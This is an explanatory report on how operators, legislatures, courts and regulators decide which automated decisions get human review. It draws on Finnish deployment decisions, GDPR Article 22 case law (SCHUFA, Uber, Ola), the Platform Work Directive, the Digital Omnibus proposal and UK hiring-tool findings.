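# Who determines which AI decisions are subject to human review

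## How the scope of human review is set

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that staff then sign. Benefit agencies, banks, employers and hospitals use it. Some software applies fixed rules that people wrote, and some uses statistical models trained on past cases. Human review means that a person looks at a decision and has the power to change it. When a system produces thousands of decisions a week, people can seldom review them all, so someone has to decide which ones to review.

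The operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions (the "controller" in data protection law, the "deployer" in the EU AI Act), often determines which decisions are subject to human review. A legislature, a court, the supplier that built the system, or the person affected may also do so. Between them, they decide what counts as a decision, which categories of decision must have a human reviewer, which individual cases go to one, what the reviewer sees and for how long, and who may appeal.

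Finland is a convenient place to observe all five, because Finnish law requires public authorities to publish a "deployment decision" for each procedure in which software decides alone. One of these documents, the KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), covers employment statements, which the employment authorities issue when a job search starts or ends. The payer of unemployment benefit, either Kela (the national social insurance institution) or an unemployment fund, relies on the statement when deciding the claim.

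A jobseeker fills in a form on the Job Market Finland website, where a notice says that software may resolve the matter. The software applies processing rules that the KEHA Centre wrote beforehand. If no rule sends the case to an official, the statement goes out without an official reading it, with a note that the procedure was automatic. The benefit payer then makes its own decision.

### What counts as a decision

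Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003), a decision is automated if data processing concludes the case and no natural person reviews and approves the result. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) therefore does not class a procedure as automated decision-making when its system drafts a decision for an officer to handle. The Act does not specify how closely the officer must read the draft.

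The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against relying much on that distinction. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies as flawed the assumption that no automated decision exists once a human supervises the system. The EDPS argues that if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It does not treat every recommendation system this way, but it wants operators to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations.

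The scope of review also depends on which step counts as the decision. The employment statement can be fully automatic while a person at the benefit office signs the decision that rests on it. Anyone who counts only benefit decisions would see the human signature and miss the automated step. Legislatures define what counts as a decision, and courts can change the scope of that definition, as the EU's Court of Justice has done for credit scores. But the operator applies the definition first, when it classifies its own procedures.

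### Which categories must have a human

The Finnish legislature requires people to decide some matters. An authority may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it needs case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. A claim for rectification, in which someone asks the authority to correct its own decision, must go to a human.

That leaves the operator to judge which matters need consideration. The KEHA Centre relies on the government bill behind the law, which allows automation when the outcome follows unambiguously from the law and the facts. The bill also allows it when the law leaves plenty of room for interpretation but the authority has a settled practice of resolving a certain type of case the same way. This second condition gives authorities wide latitude, because their own past practice can make a question of judgment eligible for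 automation.

Operators under the same Act have made quite different choices about which cases go to a person. At the National Land Survey, an application officer takes over whenever the outcome is negative, according to Maanmittauslaitos' *Automated decision-making*. Kela, by contrast, automates some refusals. Since June 2026, its software has been able to reject a healthcare bill submitted by someone on basic social assistance, the last-resort benefit, if the charge is for a missed appointment, according to Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen* (2026). Another automated procedure, described in Kela's *Yleisen asumistuen automaattipäätökset* (2024), ends a housing allowance if the recipient has not returned the annual review form by five days before the payment date. Kela sends a warning letter about two months ahead and treats the missing form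 as an unambiguous fact. Assessing why the form is missing may well require judgment, but unless one of Kela's exclusions takes the case out of the automated process, a person will consider the reason only if the recipient complains.

Legislatures can also loosen their own rules. Since January 2024, Finnish law has allowed Customs to grant certain requests for review automatically, but an official must still issue any adverse decision.

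### The routing rule

Within a category that software may handle, a routing rule determines which outputs go to a human and which take effect without one. The KEHA Centre writes its own rule, based on what it describes as a continuous risk analysis. A case can go to an official if the jobseeker's declaration does not match the information the authorities already hold. Jobseekers also have some influence, because any statement they volunteer when the authority offers a hearing before the decision goes to an official.

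The deployment decision gives examples of the selection criteria but no full list. Publishing the full list would presumably help people avoid checks. Without it, however, outsiders cannot tell what the criteria miss, and all such criteria miss something. For example, a check for discrepancies between the form and the register finds nothing when both contain the same error.

Other systems refer a decision to a person when their estimated confidence falls below a threshold set by the supplier or the operator. The EDPS cautions against assuming that difficult cases will reach a person this way. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built a mechanism for handing the case over.

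### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

An official may review only part of a case. In the KEHA Centre's "partly human processing", the official resolves the aspects that need individual consideration, and rules determine the rest. What the reviewer can notice depends on that division and on how the supplier or the operator's own developers design the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reviewer's job into steps that can each fail: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly, and the reviewer must have the authority and a workable means to act.

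Managers mostly decide how much time reviewers have. Poland's employment service ran a profiling system from 2014 to 2019 that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had formal power to override the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices. They worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many approved notices without proper review.

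Conditions like these encourage deference, a reviewer's tendency to accept the system's output. Researchers call it automation bias when a reviewer accepts output that the available evidence shows to be wrong. Deference is hard to measure from an agreement rate alone. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could reflect uncritical acceptance, a good tool, or both.

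In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into controls for EU institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, and authority for reviewers to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Operators use the checklist to assess themselves, and it is expressly not a test of legal compliance.

### Who may appeal

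The legislature is again the main decision-maker on the last point. A Finnish authority may automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can demand a full correction free of charge, from the same authority or one that belongs to the same data controller. This condition does not apply when the software simply approves a claim that concerns nobody else.

A jobseeker cannot appeal against an employment statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for the benefit decision and challenge that, first before the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then in the Insurance Court. The KEHA Centre considers these routes sufficient to satisfy the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. In practice, a person steps in when the jobseeker objects, so the jobseeker must first notice that something is wrong.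 A claimant can contest an individual outcome of the routing rule, but nobody may appeal against the deployment decision, the document in which the authority sets out how it automates.

### In the loop, on the loop, on appeal

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. (The EDPS calls this person the "operator", but this report uses that word for the organisation.) It considers oversight "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality. The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, in which a reviewer can stop an output before it takes effect.

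That definition covers two arrangements, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the decision cannot take effect until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the decision goes ahead by default, but the person can stop or change it. An older scale of automation levels put "executes if the human approves" and "gives the human a limited time to veto" one step apart, but Baum and Laux consider the two arrangements different in kind because doing nothing has the opposite effect in each.

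A required signature puts a person in the loop, even if signing has become routine. But in Baum and Laux's usage, oversight requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the process from outside, and a person who clicks "approve" on everything is only taking part in the decision. They accept that one person can both take part and oversee, though with some loss of critical distance.

A supervisor on the loop who watches live can stop a particular decision. One who reads last week's logs can only change how the system treats later cases, unless the operator holds the decisions back until the check is complete. Baum and Laux add a form of control in which people set limits beforehand on what the system may do and revise them based on experience. The KEHA Centre's processing rules appear to be an example of such limits. The official who assesses the individual part of a jobseeker's case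 is in the loop, while the staff who monitor quality afterwards are on the loop.

Review on appeal comes after the decision, like the reading of logs, but it can reverse the decision for the person concerned, so it doesn't fully fit either role. It covers only the cases that claimants bring.

### Why operators limit review

Operators have legitimate reasons for not sending most decisions to human reviewers, the most obvious being volume. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 decisions takes nearly 1,700 hours, while reviewing a tenth of them takes about 170. To review every decision with a fixed staff, an operator would have to spend less time on each, which can lead reviewers to approve decisions without properly examining them. The EDPS accepts that checking every decision in real time is often impractical in fields such as welfare.

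Faster decisions help claimants as well as saving money, since a person waiting for a benefit gains little from a second reviewer confirming an obvious award. Kela says that automating routine tasks makes its service faster and better and frees staff to advise customers. The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) makes a similar argument in *Automated decision* and adds that its system treats all similar applications in the same way. Human reviewers are not always that consistent, and Gaube and colleagues note that they can introduce their own errors and biases.

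The operators have some support in the EDPS checklist, under which a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not be in use.

These arguments are strongest when simple rules are applied to undisputed facts. Kela and the KEHA Centre say these are the decisions they automate, and neither uses machine learning for them. But even here, consistency means that a mistaken rule produces the same mistake in every similar case, and if the routing rule doesn't cover that type of case, no reviewer will see the mistake.

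### What the records show, and what a random audit adds

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 automated decisions and 300 of them are wrong. The routing rule sends 1,000 to reviewers, including 150 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers correct half of those.

| | Decisions | Wrong | Corrected | Wrong and still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Not sent | 9,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
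| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 75 | 225 |

This routing rule is fairly good. It sends a tenth of the cases to reviewers, including half of those decided wrongly, and a routed case is nine times as likely to be wrong as an unrouted one. Yet the operator has recorded only 75 errors, or 0.75% of all decisions, when the true figure is 3%. Reviewers approved 75 of the 225 wrong decisions that stand, and nobody has reviewed the other 150. Appeals may reveal some of them, but hardly any where the mistake favoured the claimant.

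More training for reviewers would help with the 75 and do nothing for the 150. For those the operator needs a random audit, in which people check cases drawn by chance, including cases that the routing rule did not select. Let auditors draw 200 of the 9,000 unrouted decisions. The share of wrong ones is p = 150/9,000, about 1.7%, so they should expect 200 × 150/9,000, or about 3.3 wrong cases. The chance that a single draw misses every error is 1 − p, and the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

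1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (1 − 150/9,000)^200 ≈ 0.97.

With 200 extra checks, the operator is about 97% likely to learn that its routing rule lets errors through, but it gets only a rough estimate of how many. In roughly 95 of 100 such audits, the auditors would find between one and seven errors, which scales up to anything from 45 to 315 wrong decisions among the 9,000. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half, as the reviewers did, the chance of finding any falls to about 81%.

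An audit of this kind measures the problem but corrects very little of it. About 147 of the 150 people would still have a wrong decision unless the operator went back to look for similar cases. The EDPS makes a related criticism of sampling in general, which is that it happens after the decision and may leave people outside the sample with errors that nobody notices. It proposes, among other remedies, checking more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This is a sensible addition, but part of the sample has to be chosen purely at random, because an audit that relies on the same risk analysis as the routing will have the same blind spots.

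The formula holds only if every case not sent to human review has the same chance of selection, and an operator that chooses the sample can violate that condition without falsifying anything. If all 150 unseen errors are among 1,000 claims from people with irregular earnings, and the operator draws its 200 cases from the other 8,000, it can truthfully report that it found no errors. It could also draw several samples and publish the one with the fewest errors, or cut the sample to 20, which lowers the chance of finding an error to about 29%. If the operator's own staff decide what counts as an error, even a fair sample can appear to contain none.

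The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It does not specify who draws the sample, although elsewhere it lists an independent third-party audit. Kela's main quality control for the rejected healthcare bills is a random sample of automatic decisions, which staff check by hand. Kela draws the sample itself, and its published decision gives the sample size only as "some" decisions.

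## The European right to human intervention: SCHUFA and Uber

Article 22 of the GDPR is the general EU rule on decisions that software makes alone. The KEHA Centre cites it when explaining how a jobseeker can reach an official. The article has applied since May 2018, and the UK has since replaced its own version. Much of what lawyers know about its limits comes from disputes over credit scores and over Uber drivers who lost access to the app.

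### Three conditions and three exceptions

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- there is a "decision";
- it is based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability, health or performance at work;
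- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The article is worded as a right, but the Court reads it as a prohibition, so an operator can breach it even if nobody complains. This matters because people often don't know that software made the decision.

An operator may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, and the Court held in SCHUFA that these include the same three rights. Decisions based on health data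 or other sensitive data are subject to tighter limits.

The operator also has to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A human can therefore enter the process before or after a decision takes effect. If an employee takes a real part in the decision beforehand, Article 22 does not apply. If software decides alone under one of the exceptions, the person affected can ask for an employee to review the decision afterwards. The operator chooses between these arrangements, and under the second it has to provide a reviewer only for those who ask.

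### What an operator gains by adding a human

Once an employee takes part, the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The prohibition then no longer applies, and neither do the right to human intervention, the right to contest and the special duty to explain. The rest of the GDPR still applies, but an operator has a reason to put a person into the process whether or not that person improves any decisions.

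A hypothetical lender refuses 10,000 applications a month. If it automates the refusals under the contract exception and 3% of applicants ask for a human, its staff spend 50 hours on 300 ten-minute reviews. If an employee instead spends 20 seconds confirming each refusal, the work takes about 56 hours, and the lender can claim that Article 22 does not apply to any of the 10,000. Token confirmation therefore takes about as much staff time as honouring the right to human intervention, and if the claim succeeds, all the applicants lose that right.

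Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in February 2018. They warn that an operator cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise operators to record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of their data processing.

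These are sensible criteria, but the operator records how it meets them in a document that it writes itself and generally need not publish. An authority or a court will usually test the claim only after somebody has complained. (Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a separate duty.)

Operators can also argue that the article does not apply to them. Uber argued that the effect on the person was not significant, and SCHUFA argued that somebody else made the decision.

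### SCHUFA: the scorer and the lender

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score, the estimated probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. To do this, it assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only informs its business partners, who make the decisions.

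OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

SCHUFA's argument has some merit. A credit agency can neither grant nor refuse a loan, and the lender may know things about the applicant that the agency does not. On that view, the lender makes the only decision, and the score is preparation for it.

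The Wiesbaden court saw that SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because it would not be making such a decision. The lender might owe her an explanation but could not give one, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. If a bank employee signed the refusal, there might be no automated decision at any stage, even though the score had largely determined the outcome.

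The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection and encourage circumvention. It held in December 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court considered the word "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a calculation.

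The Court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Such evidence about outcomes helps claimants, who cannot know how carefully a loan officer read their file. But like the agreement rate for VioGén, it does not show whether staff deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion themselves. The Court took the finding as given, so it did not need to distinguish between the two.

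Under this test, whether SCHUFA is taking automated decisions depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score could fall under Article 22 when a bank refuses almost everyone below a threshold, but not when a business gives the score little weight. SCHUFA said in response to the ruling that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive by itself. If so, Article 22 would not cover most of its scoring. The customers hold most of the evidence about how much weight they give the score.

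The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether lenders in fact draw strongly on the score and whether German law authorises scoring. The Wiesbaden court could identify only Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act as a possible authorisation, and doubted that it was sufficient because the provision regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The Court of Justice noted that if the provision were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would be in breach of the prohibition.

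The judgment's main effect is to make the company that knows how the score was calculated responsible for explaining it and providing human intervention, though it did not require banks to employ more reviewers. The change helps people whose data are wrong more than people whose data are right but whose scores fall below the lender's threshold, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

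### What a person needs in order to contest

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to dispute. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, suggested that she could not afford it. The Austrian authorities ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment, but the agency resisted, partly on grounds of trade secrecy.

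The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the outcome.

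For instance, an agency might explain that an applicant would have passed with four years at the same address instead of one. She could then check whether the agency had her address history right, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of her ability to pay €10 a month. A formula with forty weighted variables would not let her do either. But the agency chooses which variations to describe, and it may leave out those that matter most to her.

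An operator that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can therefore see the material even if the person affected cannot, but only after that person has asked for an explanation, received an inadequate one and pursued the matter.

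### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

The Uber cases concern the more common situation in which one company both runs the software and makes the decision. Dutch courts heard them because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from the app, argued that their dismissals were automated. Uber replied that people had made the decisions.

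In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of how it deactivated drivers' accounts. Software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, so the decisions were not solely automated. The software did block drivers by itself during an investigation, but the court considered such a block too temporary to have a significant effect. The drivers therefore lost on Article 22, although the court ordered Uber to disclose some of the data behind the accusations.

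On the same day, the court reached a different result for Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, and no employee was involved. The court treated this as a solely automated decision and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria it used.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its investigating team's involvement amounted to much more than a symbolic act. The employees worked at a distance, in an office in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear their qualifications or level of knowledge. No one had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

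The two courts heard much the same account and differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The District Court accepted a plausible description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal expected evidence that the procedure could change the outcome in these drivers' cases. The Court of Appeal's standard is more useful because only the operator has that evidence, and a statement that two employees must agree would be true even if they always agreed. A court would learn more from figures on how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged than from any description of the procedure.

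The failure to speak to the drivers is perhaps the most telling of these facts, because an investigator who sees only the data that triggered the alert is unlikely to find an innocent explanation for it. A driver who took a long detour may have been avoiding a closed road, and he is the one most likely to know.

In two parallel judgments on the same day, the Court of Appeal also widened what Uber and Ola had to explain. Ola had to give drivers information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it held on them, and Uber had to give them information about how its software allocated work and set fares. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified a complete refusal to provide this information.

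Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the District Court found that it had still not given two of the deactivated drivers an adequate explanation, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The drivers had established that no human had meaningfully reviewed their cases, but more than two and a half years after the first judgment they were still trying to find out what the automated decisions were based on.

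### The Dutch fine of 2026

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took up the question the Court of Appeal had raised and consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance is grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and includes time pressure and whether the reviewer can weigh factors the algorithm leaves out. Like the EDPS checklist, it focuses on the conditions in which the reviewer works rather than on whether a human is present.

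The AP also investigated Uber and fined it €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026, announcing the fine four days later. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Netherlands. The AP found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022.

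Two practices were involved, both slightly different from the one the Amsterdam courts had examined. In the first, software flagged drivers for suspected fraud and temporarily suspended them. The grounds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, as Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* reported. In the second, software suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low.

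The first practice closely resembles the temporary block that the District Court considered insignificant in 2021. The AP took the opposite view, because drivers could not earn anything through Uber while suspended. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that they lost their income from one moment to the next. For someone who pays for a car out of each week's fares, a suspension of a few days may well be significant. If the courts accept the AP's view, an operator will not be able to let software act before a human reviews the case merely by calling the first step provisional.

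Uber contests the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, whether for low ratings or any other reason. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022. It adds that its current policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

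The AP and Uber contradict each other about the facts of permanent deactivation. In its public replies about temporary suspensions, Uber discusses how long they lasted and when they stopped, but does not identify an employee who made the decisions. Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of deactivations, so it does not show how many drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

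Formosa Deportiva reported that PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped French drivers request data about algorithmic decisions affecting them, which eventually led to the investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation. Without such requests, the suspensions could have gone unnoticed, because no Uber employee had to review them and the company had not properly informed the drivers.

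Uber announced in August that it would appeal, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board recorded that the company had appealed and that no court had issued a final decision. The appeal may take years. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, noted that three earlier Dutch fines against the company were also unresolved.

### Decisions that a human must take

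The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not let the operator avoid this requirement by relying on a contract or on consent. Even a brief fraud suspension like Uber's would need a human decision.

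The directive also removes much of the incentive to add a token reviewer. Workers have a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system has taken *or supported*, so a platform cannot avoid this duty by having an employee confirm the output. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

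The legislature has reserved only some decisions for humans. Software may still allocate jobs and set pay, subject to explanation and review. For the reserved decisions, the directive does not specify how long a person must spend on a case or require them to speak to the worker, so the team in Kraków might satisfy the literal requirement. However, platforms must give the staff who oversee their systems the training and authority to override automated decisions, and must protect them from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. This could reveal a problem that no individual worker had noticed.

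Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) calls the result a ban on "firing by algorithm". In most of the EU, drivers cannot yet enforce this ban against a platform, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass that legislation. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it.

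Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. It suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. The Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

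### The proposal to amend Article 22

The directive narrows what platforms may automate, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed making automation easier for operators in general. Its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, included two changes to Article 22. The first replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that operators may take them, but only in the three situations where they are already allowed. The second specified that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

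AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this change from a right to a permission as a move away from the general ban. The change may matter less than it appears to, since the word "only" would still rule out everything beyond the three exceptions. Its clearest drawback would be that it removes the wording from which the Court of Justice derived the prohibition.

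The change to "necessary" matters more. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, an operator relying on the contract exception must show that it has no effective, less intrusive alternative, and review by an employee may be such an alternative. Under the new wording, the option of using an employee would no longer count against automation. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because an operator's business model depends on it.

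The Commission argues that the change gives operators legal certainty. A lender would not have to prove that it could not have employed people to assess small loans. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention, but would have to ask for it after the refusal.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed course at least once. An early compromise draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed in March. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 21 May, amends the article again. It restores the wording of a right and keeps the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. But it appears to retain the Commission's point about necessity, because its preamble explains that an operator may automate a decision that a human could also take. Where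 several automated methods work equally well, the draft directs the operator to choose the least intrusive, and this comparison does not include a decision by an employee.

The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Public argument about it has centred on the use of personal data for AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes on pseudonymised data, research, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament adopts its own position. Operators remain bound by the current Article 22 until the two agree on a text.

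## Hiring tools in Britain and California

Britain has loosened the rule that the EU is still debating. Since 5 February 2026, UK employers have generally been able to let software reject job applicants without a human reading their applications, as long as they tell the applicants and let them challenge the result. Less than eight weeks later, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported that many employers were probably already relying on automated decisions. These employers lacked some of the necessary safeguards, and most believed that their managers were making the decisions.

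### What employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The exercise was not an audit or an investigation. According to the report's *Key findings* chapter, it covered employers' procedures, not what happened to applicants. The chapter names no employers or tools. A few dozen volunteers cannot show how common a practice is in Britain. Employers that doubted their own compliance may well have declined to take part, so practices across Britain could be worse than the report suggests.

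The tools commonly produce a "fit" score by analysing a candidate's written answers or skills tests for features, such as adaptability, that the recruiter has chosen and weighted. Employers generally said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. Most therefore regarded their tools as decision support, which would put the tools outside the rules on automated decisions.

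The ICO disputes this claim in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Managers simply confirmed these candidates' scores or did nothing.

Hiring managers and psychologists help design the scoring long before anyone applies, so they cannot change the result for a particular person. Baum and Laux treat limits that people set beforehand as a form of control, but in the ICO's view such limits do not make an automated rejection a human decision.

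The "decision support" label also affects the statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of its draft guidance, cites a government survey in which 1% of businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems decision support, and infers that the true figure is low because humans remain involved. Its own hiring study gives reason to doubt this, because employers used the same label for decisions that nobody had meaningfully reviewed. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The two surveys covered very different populations, but the government survey probably misses much automated hiring.

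### Red, amber and green

In the ICO's case study, a tool shows the recruiting manager each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

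Officially, the employer sends every candidate to a human, but the manager has limited time and the colours indicate where to spend it. Whoever chose the weights and set the boundaries between the colours has in effect decided whose answers a human reads, perhaps without meaning to.

As a result, different rules can apply to two applicants for the same job. Suppose the manager reads a green candidate's answers, weighs them against her CV and turns her down. A human made that decision, so the rules on automated decisions do not entitle her to human review. A red candidate whom the manager rejected at a glance is entitled to human review and to information about the decision. Both may receive the same email, and the red candidate is unlikely to hear of his rights because the employer believes that a manager rejected him. For an amber candidate, the rules that apply depend on whether the manager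 read the file.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and answers, has the CVs as well, and then decides on each candidate. That counts as meaningful human involvement. As in Uber's case, a reader could not distinguish the two employers from a description of the procedure, but might be able to from the dashboard if it records which answers the manager opened and for how long.

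Even a conscientious employer seldom learns that it has rejected the wrong person, because it never sees how that person would have done the job. It would help to have managers read a random sample of the applications marked red, without seeing the colour. The employer would then learn how many of those candidates the managers would have interviewed.

### Articles 22A to 22D

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so an applicant whom software rejected in January 2026 still comes under the old rule.

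Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO says its guidance had long required meaningful involvement, so the Act mostly confirmed the existing test. The test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Anyone applying the definition must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes fit scores.

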